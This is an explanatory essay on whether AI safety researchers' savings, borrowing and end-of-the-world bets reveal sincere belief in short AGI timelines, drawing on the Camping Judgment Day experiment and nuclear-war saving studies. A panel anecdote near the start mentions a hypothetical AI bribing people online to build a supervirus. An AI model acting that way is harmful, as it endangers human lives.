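# Do AI safety researchers act on their stated AGI timelines? Evidence from bets, saving, borrowing, children and long commitments

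## The sceptics' challenge, and what a choice can reveal about a belief

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, within a few years. A person's *timeline* is the probability distribution they assign to AGI's arrival date, for example 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2033. People in the field use a separate term, *p(doom)*, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A researcher's timeline does not determine their p(doom), so someone who expects AGI next year may also expect it to go well.

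Pensions, mortgages and doctorates all depend on expectations about the next ten to forty years, so a short AGI timeline ought to affect decisions about them. Sceptics doubt that it does. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a festival panel at which a computer science professor gave a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in ten years or so. The professor cheerfully made the audience laugh with his account of an AI that bribes people online to build a supervirus. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom conceded that the matter was none of his business, but he guessed that the professor saw where the questions were leading and was reluctant to say that his forecast "had no effect at all" on his own life. This is only a guess about one academic, and Bloom did not find out whether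 he had a pension.

Two economists at George Mason University also doubt that AI pessimists believe their own forecasts, and they point to how the pessimists handle their money. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Bryan Caplan (2026) says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and adds that if such people took their view seriously "they obviously would so borrow". Caplan (2017) had already paid the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, to be repaid with $200 if the world survives to 2030. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), his colleague Tyler Cowen complained that when he asks pessimists whether they have bet on falling markets, many answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen wrote that short positions, which are bets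 that prices will fall, "reveal your true soul". He suggested that the pessimists make no such bets because they sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

Bloom, Caplan and Cowen all rely on revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people want or believe from their choices rather than their statements. The method is appealing because anyone can make a forecast for free, while contributing to a pension costs money every month.

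Different forecasts would lead people to act quite differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios compared his figure with those of better-known people: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, at 10% to 20% for extinction; Elon Musk at up to 20%; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25% for things going "really, really badly".

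These are p(doom) figures, and those from Hinton, Musk and Amodei have no dates, so they are not a reason to cancel a pension this year. Hubinger puts the chance of AI-caused extinction within ten years at more than 10%, so he must also put the chance that AI capable of causing it will arrive in that time at more than 10%. A timeline gives the probability of AGI by a certain date. For example, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, where AGI means AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

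The probability a person gives to extinction matters as much as the date they expect it. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance of extinction comes to about 1% a year. It cuts the expected value of money saved for later by a tenth, which would hardly show in anyone's bank statements. The professor's 99% comes to about 37% a year, so the sceptics' challenge is strong against him, but much weaker against most of the people they usually direct it at.

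### Three explanations for a stated timeline

Suppose a researcher says AGI is likely within five years. She may sincerely believe this, based on what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, and let the belief guide her private choices.

She may instead have a motivated belief. Such a belief also guides her private choices, and she would pass a lie detector test, but she holds it partly because it brings her money, status or belonging. Cowen suggests a version of this in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). He writes a mock speech for the worriers, in which they cling to the dramatic fear because it is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". He also says that he is no fan of psychoanalysing people's views, and his only evidence for this diagnosis is the number of errors he thinks clever people make about finance.

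The remaining possibility is that the claim is performative, meaning that she makes it for its effect on an audience and does not act on it in private. Hubinger's statement came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took it for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios also pointed out that influential figures in AI had been saying much the same for years, which weakens any explanation based on the date of the offering. Cory Doctorow's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, posted under the name mostlysignssomeportents (2026), called worry about AI becoming intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

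Private behaviour can help show whether someone holds a belief or only professes it. It shows almost nothing about whether the belief came from evidence or from motivated reasoning, because people act on both kinds of belief. A man who has emptied his pension because he thinks AGI is coming has shown that he means it, but he may still have picked up the idea from his friends. Sceptics tend to treat "they don't really believe it" and "they have no good grounds for it" as one charge, but evidence about savings is relevant only to the first claim.

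Cowen's "deep down" suggestion fits none of the three very well. His worrier is not lying to anybody, but his verdict never affects his choices. In a philosophical version of the idea, people who report bizarre beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, have mistaken something they imagine for something they believe. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts this in *Believing in Shmeliefs*. He argues that some of those reports are insincere, and that the content of the beliefs explains much of the remaining evidence, with no need to posit a strange half-believing attitude. His examples are beliefs such as conspiracy theories, but his point about content also applies to beliefs about AGI. Before concluding that such a belief is hollow because it changes nothing, it helps to ask what a person who fully held it would have reason to change.

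### Four futures that call for different behaviour

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't specify what AGI will do. Someone with a short timeline still has at least four possible futures to plan for, including one in which the forecast is wrong, since even a confident forecaster leaves some probability for error. These futures call for different financial decisions.

| Future | Money saved for old age | Money borrowed now for later repayment |
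|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the period | Worth what it always was | Costs the usual interest |
| AGI with catastrophe | Worth nothing | Nobody collects the debt |
| AGI with abundance | Hardly matters | Easy to repay |
| AGI that replaces wages while money still matters | Worth more than ever | Dangerous, since the salary has gone |

Expecting either catastrophe or abundance weakens the case for saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who have examined what financial markets imply about AI forecasts, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. People who expect to be dead or far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money, and real interest rates (interest after inflation) rise in either case. A reader of Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and economics, applied similar reasoning to individuals, commenting that if AGI will make everyone either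 dead or rich, a sensible person stops saving for retirement and takes out as many loans as possible.

The reader's advice goes badly wrong if AGI takes over paid work and people still have to buy food and housing, because they then have to live on whatever they own when their salaries stop. How much this matters depends on the odds, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a saved dollar is worth 1 in a world without AGI, 0 after a catastrophe, 0.1 amid abundance and 3 where wages have disappeared, ignoring investment returns. Two researchers both give AGI an 80% chance within the period. One splits the 80 points into 20 for catastrophe, 20 for abundance and 40 for lost wages. The expected worth of a saved dollar to her is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.42, so she should save more than her neighbours do. Her colleague splits the points into 40, 35 and 5, gets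 0.385, and should save a good deal less. Because their timelines are identical, an observer who knew only the 80% could not say which of them was behaving inconsistently.

Investment returns add another complication, which has misled some of the sceptics. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes to disagree with him, says that his median expectation is an enormous economic boost from AI, with a smaller but real chance that it kills everyone. Anyone who thinks that has an obvious reason to own shares. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly of the "buy Nvidia" kind, and that he regrets ignoring a suggestion to take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. He argues that, in financial terms, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble. He finds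 it a little embarrassing for the safety camp that its portfolio looks so much like an optimist's. Many sincere believers would therefore have an ordinary-looking brokerage account full of technology shares, as do plenty of people with no view on AGI.

Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that everything ends still has reason to save something, because a penniless old age in the other 5% would be bad enough to justify it. Defenders of the worriers often make this point by saying that one should plan for the world in which the plan matters. But at those odds each saved dollar has a twentieth of its usual expected value, while a dollar spent today keeps its full value, so it is hard to see how the monthly contribution could stay the same. The defence works if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but at 99% it does not answer Bloom's question.

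A forecast can also be too vague to act on. The blog Strange Loop Canon starts from Cowen's puzzlement about why pessimists do not trade on their views, but partly abandons it. Someone who expects disaster but has no idea how it will unfold, or whether anybody will notice it coming, has nothing definite to buy or sell. Without a specific outcome and some idea of what would lead to it, the blog concludes, "there are no real beliefs you can bet on, only opinions". This argument defends the pessimists against the charge of hypocrisy, but it also implies that their forecast is vaguer than it sounds.

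### How much one act can show

Behaviour still provides some evidence of whether a belief is sincere. A likelihood ratio can express the strength of that evidence as how many times more probable an observed act is if the belief is sincere than if it is not.

Suppose, for illustration only, that 30% of people who sincerely believe in a short timeline stop saving for retirement, along with 10% of people who profess the belief insincerely. Finding that someone has stopped then favours sincerity by 3 to 1 (0.3 / 0.1). Finding that someone still saves is much weaker evidence of insincerity, with a ratio of about 0.78 (0.7 / 0.9), because most people in both groups still save. An observer who thought a researcher was 50% likely to be sincere would raise that to 75% on learning that she had stopped saving, and would lower it only to about 44% on learning that she had not.

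The lopsidedness follows from the assumption that only 30% of sincere believers stop saving. If nearly all of them did, keeping a pension would be strong evidence of insincerity. Caplan in effect claims a figure near 100% when he says that pessimists "obviously" would borrow. The four futures are the main reason for thinking the figure is much lower. The 10% for insincere people is above zero because not saving is pleasant in itself and AGI is a very good excuse for it, even if nobody would give up a pension for show. The same reader who described the dead-or-rich argument added that thin excuses for not saving for retirement are a "time-honored activity", and that he was unsure how much of the behaviour to credit to principle. The larger the share of non-savers who would not have saved anyway, the weaker the evidence that not saving gives of sincere belief.

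A sceptic could reply that the case rests on the researcher's acts taken together, not on any one of them. She has a pension, a thirty-year mortgage, a child at a fee-paying school, a long degree behind her and no unusual debts. If each act has a likelihood ratio of 0.78, multiplying all five gives about 0.28, which lowers a 50% probability that she is sincere to 22%. But this multiplication is valid only if the acts are independent once we know whether she is sincere, and they are obviously not, since a cautious temperament or a conventional spouse would produce all five. The true combined ratio is somewhere between 0.78 and 0.28, and nobody has measured where.

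AI safety researchers spend their working lives on the problem they say they fear, but this can't show which of them are sincere, because everyone in the group does it. The ratio is therefore exactly 1. The choice of career could still be evidence about a particular person who gave up a better-paid or more secure job to make it.

### When money is worth a different amount in the predicted world

Likelihood ratios treat a choice as a noisy sign of belief, but decision theorists have found a deeper problem than noise. A choice depends both on how probable a person thinks an outcome is and on how much they would value money if it happened. An observer could not separate the two from choices alone, even if the person were perfectly rational and the observer could watch everything they did.

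Jean Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) describes a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election. She also thinks his victory would be such an irreversible disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she won. She will therefore not bet on him, and anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it backwards. This is called state-dependent utility, because the value of money to her depends on which state of the world comes about.

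The arithmetic is short. Let p be someone's probability of AGI by some date, let a be the value to that person of an extra dollar if AGI has arrived, and let n be its value if it has not. Offer a small bet that wins b dollars in the event of AGI and loses c dollars otherwise. The person gains from accepting when

p × a × b > (1 − p) × n × c.

The longest odds the person will give, c / b, are then p / (1 − p) multiplied by a / n. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every future will mistake this product for the person's odds on AGI. Using the invented values from before, suppose the person's true belief is 50%. If the person expects abundance, a / n is 0.1, and the observer infers a belief of 9%. If the person expects lost wages, a / n is 3, and the observer infers 75%. If the person expects extinction, a is zero, and the observer infers a belief that AGI will never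 happen, whatever p is.

Larger stakes can make a bet a worse guide to belief. Baccelli discusses a well-known case in decision theory about a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist tries to infer his estimate of the odds from his bets. Mr Smith thinks the chances are even, but he would become far more cautious about money if she died. Baccelli represents this by making the utility of a sum equal to the sum itself if she lives and to its square root if she dies. Mr Smith can bet on her death, which he thinks is 50% likely, or on a side event that can occur only if she lives, which he thinks is 10% likely. With a prize of 100, the bet on death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on the side event has one of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the side event, as if he thought it likelier. With a prize of 9, the expected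 utilities are 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks death, although his beliefs haven't changed. Similarly, a researcher's $100 bet and what she does with her life savings could suggest quite different probabilities of AGI even if her beliefs are consistent.

What else a person stands to gain or lose from an event can also distort the probability inferred from their choices. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), a chapter that reprints 1988 work by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, compares three standard ways of extracting a probability from an expert: lotteries, scoring rules (which pay according to the accuracy of a forecast) and promissory notes (which pay out if the event occurs). If each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert as the last, all three give the expert's true probability. If extra dollars are worth less as the expert gets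 richer, as they are for most people, the lottery still works, but only if the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event, which the chapter calls the no-stakes condition. The other two methods also require the payments to be very small.

Few people in AI could meet the no-stakes condition. Suppose a researcher at an AI company owns shares that will leave her with $400,000 if AGI arrives and $100,000 if it does not, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much to her if AGI arrives as if it does not, so a / n is 1/4. If she believes that AGI is 50% likely, she will bet as though she thought it 20% likely. This holds however small the bet, because the distortion comes from her shares. She already does well if AGI arrives, so she hedges by favouring bets that pay out if it does not. An academic colleague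 with no shares and a salary that AGI would eliminate has the opposite motive, and may bet on AGI as insurance against losing that salary. An observer comparing their bets would conclude that the academic thinks AGI is more likely, even though both think it is 50% likely.

Baccelli discusses a theorem by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler which shows how, in theory, to recover a person's beliefs despite state-dependent utility. It requires information about preferences that go beyond any choice the person faces, and Baccelli argues that every complete solution will require the same. In practice, someone has to ask the researcher what she thinks money will be worth after AGI. The sceptics wanted to look at conduct because they did not trust what people say, but they need to trust some of what people say in order to interpret the conduct. The most informative case would be a person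 who states which of the four futures she expects, and what follows for her finances, before an outsider checks her accounts.

### Odd behaviour has an audience

Even a researcher who believes her AGI forecast and has worked out what it implies may not visibly act on it. Professionals have a ready-made plan for a world without AGI (get a degree, take a job, buy a house, pay into a pension), but no such plan exists for worlds with AGI. Departing from the usual plan takes effort and unsettles spouses, parents and employers.

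Advocates have even more to lose by acting this way. If a researcher trying to persuade a legislator that AI could be dangerous mentioned that he had cashed in his pension and spent it on travel and a bunker, he would show that he was sincere, but the legislator would want to end the meeting. A researcher who sincerely thinks that persuading governments is the best hope of survival therefore has a good reason to keep his pension and look conventional. For people who work in persuasion, sincere alarm may produce the same conventional life that Caplan and Cowen count against them.

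A performer, by contrast, has reason to choose gestures that are easy to make and easy to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of sincere believers and 15% of performers would make some showy public sacrifice. The ratio is then about 0.67, so the sacrifice is slight evidence against sincerity. Private choices avoid this problem, because people have little reason to set their pension contributions or the length of a loan for show. But outsiders seldom see these choices. Most of what anyone knows about the private finances of AI safety researchers comes from researchers who chose to talk about them, and a choice that someone announces can also be made for show.

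Bloom's conversation with the professor had this problem, because any answer would have been public and given to a sceptical writer at a festival. If the professor believed his 99% estimate and had a pension, he would have looked inconsistent. If he believed it and had spent the pension, he might have looked unhinged. If he did not believe it, he had good reason to change the subject. He would therefore have avoided the question in all three cases.

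## How people who expected the end have behaved when researchers measured it

In May 2011 four economists put a question similar to Bloom's to people who expected the world to end within two weeks. Bloom had asked his aloud at a festival with nothing at stake, but the economists asked people in private, and money depended on their answers. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) studied followers of Harold Camping, a broadcaster who ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States.

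Camping had calculated from the Bible that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and read God's seven-day warning to Noah as a prophecy that the world would end 7,000 years after the flood, counting each day as a thousand years. He said the saved would ascend to heaven that day and everyone else would suffer on Earth until 21 October, when God would destroy all creation. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction, some of it on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

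This doctrine suited an economic experiment well because it implied that money would be useless after 21 May to both the saved and the damned. Many followers were unsure which group they belonged to, but either way they had reason to prefer money before that date.

### Five dollars now or up to $500 later

The researchers set up a table outside a Bible study that Camping led in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. They paid each volunteer $5 in cash for taking part, then offered a further choice between a $5 cheque that day and a larger cheque payable in four weeks. To find the later sum that each person thought exactly as good as $5 now, they used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a standard procedure in experimental economics. It had four steps:

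1. The participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. If she wanted none of them, she circled a box marked "I prefer $5 today". The smallest amount she circled was her cutoff.
2. A researcher flipped either one coin or four. Unless every coin came up heads, her choice had no effect.
3. If every coin did come up heads, the researchers drew one ball from a bag.
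4. If she had circled the amount on the ball, she received a cheque for that amount, post-dated by four weeks. If she had not, she received a $5 cheque dated that day.

Participants do best by answering honestly, because the ball determines the size of the later cheque and their answer determines only whether they take it. If someone who needs $20 to make the wait worthwhile claims to need $50, and the ball is marked $30, she gets $5 instead of a cheque she would have preferred. If she claims to need only $10, and the ball is marked $15, she has to wait four weeks for $15 when she would rather have had the $5.

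For a perfectly patient person, a cutoff translates directly into a belief. Someone who gave the prophecy a 50% chance would need $10 after 21 May to match $5 before it, and someone who gave it 80% would need $25. But few people are perfectly patient, and some might not trust strangers to honour a post-dated cheque or might misunderstand the procedure. The researchers therefore made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they believe nobody can know the date. Impatience, distrust and confusion should have affected both groups about equally.

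The coins varied how much money followers could expect to lose by acting on their belief. Participants with one coin had a 50% chance that their choice would count, and those with four had a 6% chance. Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect $79 from the draw if it took place, so a follower who refused every later cheque gave up about $74 if the world survived. The expected cost of refusing was therefore $37 with one coin and less than $5 with four.

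### What Camping's followers chose

The researchers dropped four people from the Family Radio group: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two visitors who were not members. That left 23 followers and 29 Adventists. Twenty-two of the followers would not give up $5 now for any later amount below $500, and the other wanted at least $200. The median Adventist wanted $7, and the average was about $20. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

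The median Adventist in effect valued a dollar in four weeks at 71 cents. If the followers were equally impatient, a cutoff of $500 implies that they were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. By the same arithmetic, the follower who wanted $200 was about 96.5% sure. The researchers could not distinguish 98.6% from complete certainty, because ethics rules prevented them from offering sums large enough to look coercive. Whether participants had one coin or four made no detectable difference in either group.

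Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context". Cowen later argued on the same blog that AI pessimists, deep down, don't really mean what they say.

Newspapers had already reported that believers were emptying their bank accounts and winding down their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were doing similar things. These reports are weaker evidence than the experiment because reporters look for the most striking cases, and a believer who gives up his savings in front of his congregation may partly want its admiration. In the experiment, participants chose privately, and the researchers did not record their names and controlled the payments. The results also cover ordinary members who would never have made the news. About half of those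 approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some people in both groups objected that taking part resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the researchers suspect that they missed some of the most devout.

The stakes were still small. A follower with private doubts might have willingly given up $37 in expected winnings to keep faith, particularly just after a Bible study and a questionnaire about his religion. The experiment makes it hard to believe that most followers privately dismissed the date and would have taken the money. It is weaker evidence about a follower who was, say, 70% sure and would have felt disloyal betting against Camping.

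Even so, the offer separated the two groups far better than a pension would. About 96% of the followers refused every amount below $500. At most one of the 29 Adventists could have done so, because two would have pushed their average well above $20. If Adventists are a fair stand-in for people who profess the prophecy without believing it, refusing has a likelihood ratio of about 28 to 1 in favour of sincerity. Accepting a smaller sum has a ratio of about 1 to 22, which is strong evidence against sincerity. The samples are too small for precise ratios, but both are far from the 0.78 for keeping a pension in the earlier example. They differ because a follower who was sure of the date had almost no reason to want the later cheque, while a researcher who is sure of AGI may have several reasons to want a pension.

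Augenblick and colleagues argue that the followers had, in a sense, chosen their belief. In their formal model of motivated belief, complete faith earns a place in heaven if the prophecy is true, but it also leads believers to spend money they will need if it is false. People who already find the prophecy fairly plausible accept this trade-off and believe completely, while everyone else keeps their original doubts. The model implies that borderline believers should return to doubt when belief costs them more money, which is why the researchers varied the coins. They suggest that this did not happen because nobody in their small sample was borderline, or because people need more time to adjust.

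The experiment does little to support this theory over the simpler explanation that followers found Camping's arithmetic convincing. A follower who was convinced by it, and had no motive to believe it, would have refused the same cheques. The survey showed people clustered at near-certainty or near-disbelief, as the model predicts. But Camping had told his audience that there was no longer any question about the date, so people who accepted his authority would also have been certain.

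The followers sincerely believed the prophecy, but it was wrong. The researchers collected 1,538 messages from an online forum about it, from the month before 21 May and the month after. Two hours after the predicted start, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had misunderstood how to count time and that the event would begin at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

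### People who were afraid but unsure

Camping's followers were almost certain that Judgment Day would come on a date less than two weeks away. In timing and certainty, most people who worry about AI are more like the Adventists, who on average gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes. Most of the Adventists would still wait four weeks for a few extra dollars, which was consistent with their belief. A 40% chance spread over forty years is about 0.1% in any four weeks, which should add only half a cent to the later payment they would value as much as $5 today.

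Nuclear war is a less exotic comparison, because ordinary people feared it for decades while economists recorded how much they saved. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) proposed that a greater threat makes people plan less far ahead and less willing to put off spending. He tested this on the post-war American economy by adding measures of perceived threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. The effect of fear is hard to isolate in national figures, because inflation, taxes and share prices were changing too.

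Surveys of individuals avoid some of that difficulty. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. They also planned to save less, relative to what they were already saving. The relationship was statistically significant and held after Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, although a significant effect can still be small. Unmeasured gloominess or impatience could also make a person both fear war and spend freely.

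The same paper reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. The 1983 figure ought to trouble anyone who expects stated fears to show up plainly in people's finances. If everyone in that 52% had expected a war to make money worthless, half the country would have thought that a dollar saved for 1994 had lost at least half its value. Some of them may have given Gallup a number they did not believe. Others may have imagined a war they would survive, after which savings would be very useful.

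Whether people save more or less when they expect a disaster can depend on what they think will follow it. Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending*, found that European households who expected a longer conflict anticipated higher inflation, higher taxes and lower growth, and cut their spending. These households expected to be poorer but still to need money, much like a researcher who expects to lose her salary because of AGI. Russett and Slemrod's more fearful respondents, by contrast, saved less. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, since there is still little research on public responses to nuclear weapons. Kause and co-authors (2026) systematically mapped that research and found renewed interest but only limited progress beyond scattered, one-off studies.

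Young people are too pessimistic about surviving the next few years. *YOLO*, by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, reports survey evidence that a 28-year-old man puts his chance of living another five years at 92.8%, when the actuarial figure is 99.4%. He thinks he is twelve times as likely to die in that time as he really is. Older people are too optimistic, and a 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 puts it at 82.4%. The researchers attribute these errors to the causes of death that come most readily to mind at each age.

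Heimer and colleagues then replaced the actuarial probabilities in a standard economic model of lifetime saving with the surveyed beliefs. In the paper's published version of 2019, this change makes the young in the model save 26% less and retirees run down their assets 27% more slowly. It also improves the model's fit to data on actual spending by 88%. Nobody observed young people cutting their saving by 26%, but the survey data also show that people with more distorted beliefs about mortality save differently.

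The young man overestimates his risk of dying by about 1.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than the 1% a year implied by Hubinger's figure for extinction. The comparison is rough, because the model uses beliefs about every stage of life and Hubinger spoke only of the next decade. It does suggest that someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of extinction could cut their saving by more than the 10% one might guess from the lower expected value of each dollar saved. A cut of a quarter would still be hard for others to notice, because someone who would otherwise save 10% of her salary would save 7.5%.

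### Offering AI researchers the same choice

An investigator could offer AI researchers a choice between $100 today and a larger sum in several years. Let p be the chance that money is worthless by then, T the number of years, and r the yearly rate at which the researcher discounts money that she will still be able to use. The later sum that matches $100 today is

100 × (1 + r)^T / (1 − p).

At a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives these answers:

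| Chance that money is worthless by the payment date | Sum in 5 years that matches $100 today | Sum in 10 years that matches $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $128 | $163 |
| 10% | $142 | $181 |
| 50% | $255 | $326 |
| 90% | $1,276 | $1,629 |
| 99% | $12,763 | $16,289 |

Bloom's professor, who sees a 99% chance of extinction in ten years, should choose $100 now over $16,000 in a decade. He could not justify choosing the $16,000 by citing his children or his old age, because his forecast makes both irrelevant to the choice. A researcher who shares Hubinger's 10% estimate, and expects money to keep its value if humanity survives, should require a later payment only $18 larger than someone with no such fear would.

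Catastrophe and abundance have the same effect, as they do with saving, so a researcher who is 90% sure of either within five years should ask for $1,276.

Expecting the third kind of AGI future, in which wages vanish and money still matters, would hide a researcher's short timeline. Both researchers in the earlier example gave AGI an 80% chance, but the first valued a saved dollar at 1.42 and the second at 0.385. Dividing $128 by these values gives about $90 for the first and $330 for the second. The first would do better to bank the $100 herself than to accept $90 later, so she would ask for $128, the same as someone who expects no AGI. To avoid misreading her, the investigator would also have to ask what she expects money to be worth.

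The formula also assumes that a participant thinks of the $100 as money to spend. If she thinks of it as money to invest, her answer won't depend on p, because her investment would face the same catastrophe as the promised payment. She would ask only for what the $100 could have earned. At 5% a year this is $128, even if she believes that p is 90%. If she owns AI shares and expects them to return 20% a year, she will ask for $249, and the investigator will infer that she thinks p is about 49%, whatever she actually believes. The Adventists evidently thought about spending, since they wanted an extra $2 to wait four weeks for $5, which is far more than a bank would pay in interest. But AI researchers tend to be better paid and may be more used to thinking about returns. Replacing both sums with something that must be used on the day, such as restaurant meals, would reduce this problem.

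Waiting five years for a payment also requires more trust than waiting four weeks for a cheque, so an independent trustee would have to hold the money. Machine-learning researchers of similar age and income who expect AGI much later or not at all could serve as the comparison group, as the Adventists did. Asking each person about several dates would help separate ordinary impatience from beliefs about AGI. Impatience raises the required sum smoothly as the payment date gets later, but someone who firmly expects AGI around 2030 should demand much more for a payment in 2032 than for one in 2029.

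Even a careful version of the experiment would work best on people with extreme views, because individual answers vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the end of the world. Among the Adventists, the average cutoff was almost three times the median. A researcher who puts p at 90% should ask for ten times as much as a colleague who puts it at zero, and an experiment with a few dozen people could detect that. A researcher who puts p at 10% should ask for only 11% more than that colleague, a difference the experiment would probably miss.

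## Bets that the world will end

Camping's followers had to choose between a small sum before the predicted end and a larger one after it. People who fear AI face much the same choice in an end-of-the-world bet. An ordinary wager is useless to them because the loser pays after the event, when nobody would be alive to collect. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described an alternative for Econlib (2012), which he called an "uninsurance policy". The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist returns the money with a premium if the world survives to the agreed date. If the world ends first, the pessimist has had extra money to spend in the meantime.

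### Three bets and their terms

Caplan and Yudkowsky made their $100 bet in January 2017. If the world survives to 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published, and they favor Caplan. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would lose even if AI took everyone's job or killed all but a few thousand people. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir owes the money, but only if the inheritance exceeds $200.

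Vasco Grilo, a donor who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, arranged a larger bet in 2024. He had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause, so he looked for someone very worried about AI. He chose Greg Colbourn, who is a campaigner and donor, not a researcher. Colbourn supports PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI. He told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

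*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 4 June 2024) sets out the terms of the bet. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. The money would go to Grilo or to an organisation he names, which at the time was The Humane League, an animal charity.

Colbourn made another bet in 2026, this time with Caplan. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan called this a much better deal for him than his bet with Yudkowsky, since he would double his money in under four years. He added that pessimists should take the opposite view, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. He also wrote that only Yudkowsky had previously tried to make this bet with him.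 Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan and failed, so his offer may never have reached Caplan.

Each bet doubles the optimist's money after inflation, so the implied yearly interest rate is 2^(1/T) − 1, where T is the length of the bet in years. The rate is about 5.5% for Yudkowsky's 13-year bet and about 21% for Colbourn's 3.67-year bet with Grilo. The 2026 bet runs for less than four years, so its rate is at least 19%.

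### What each side has to believe

One of Grilo's readers could not see why anyone would take Colbourn's side of the bet, since he would have to pay if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Another reader replied that Colbourn was using the money to try to prevent the catastrophe. If PauseAI's €10,000 did prevent it, he would owe €20,000, which he would presumably be glad to pay.

Grilo worked out his own side in terms of what he would otherwise have earned. He keeps his investments in a fund of global shares, which he assumed would return 5% a year after inflation. Over 3.67 years, €10,000 would grow to

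€10,000 × 1.05^3.67 ≈ €12,000.

Colbourn's promise of €20,000 is worth more than €12,000 if the chance of repayment is above 60%. Grilo expected to get 90% of the bet's potential benefits, which would leave him about €8,000 more to give to animal welfare than he had put in. By his own figures, the chance of extinction before the payment date was about one in 2.7 million. Nearly all of the 10% he deducted must therefore be for the risk that Colbourn would not pay in full, so Grilo was betting mainly on Colbourn's reliability.

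Let p be Colbourn's probability that the world ends before he has to pay, and suppose that a euro does as much good in 2024 as in 2028. He gets €10,000 for his cause and expects to repay (1 − p) × €20,000, so he breaks even when p is 50%. Grilo thought Colbourn's p was slightly below 50%, because Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly after January 2028. If p were 45%, Colbourn would expect to lose €1,000.

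This break-even figure is a probability of doom. Colbourn puts the chance of doom at 90% once AGI exists, so a 50% chance of doom by the end of 2027 requires at least a 56% chance of AGI by then (0.5 / 0.9).

A euro may also do more good now than later. If it does m times as much, Colbourn gains whenever

p > 1 − m / 2.

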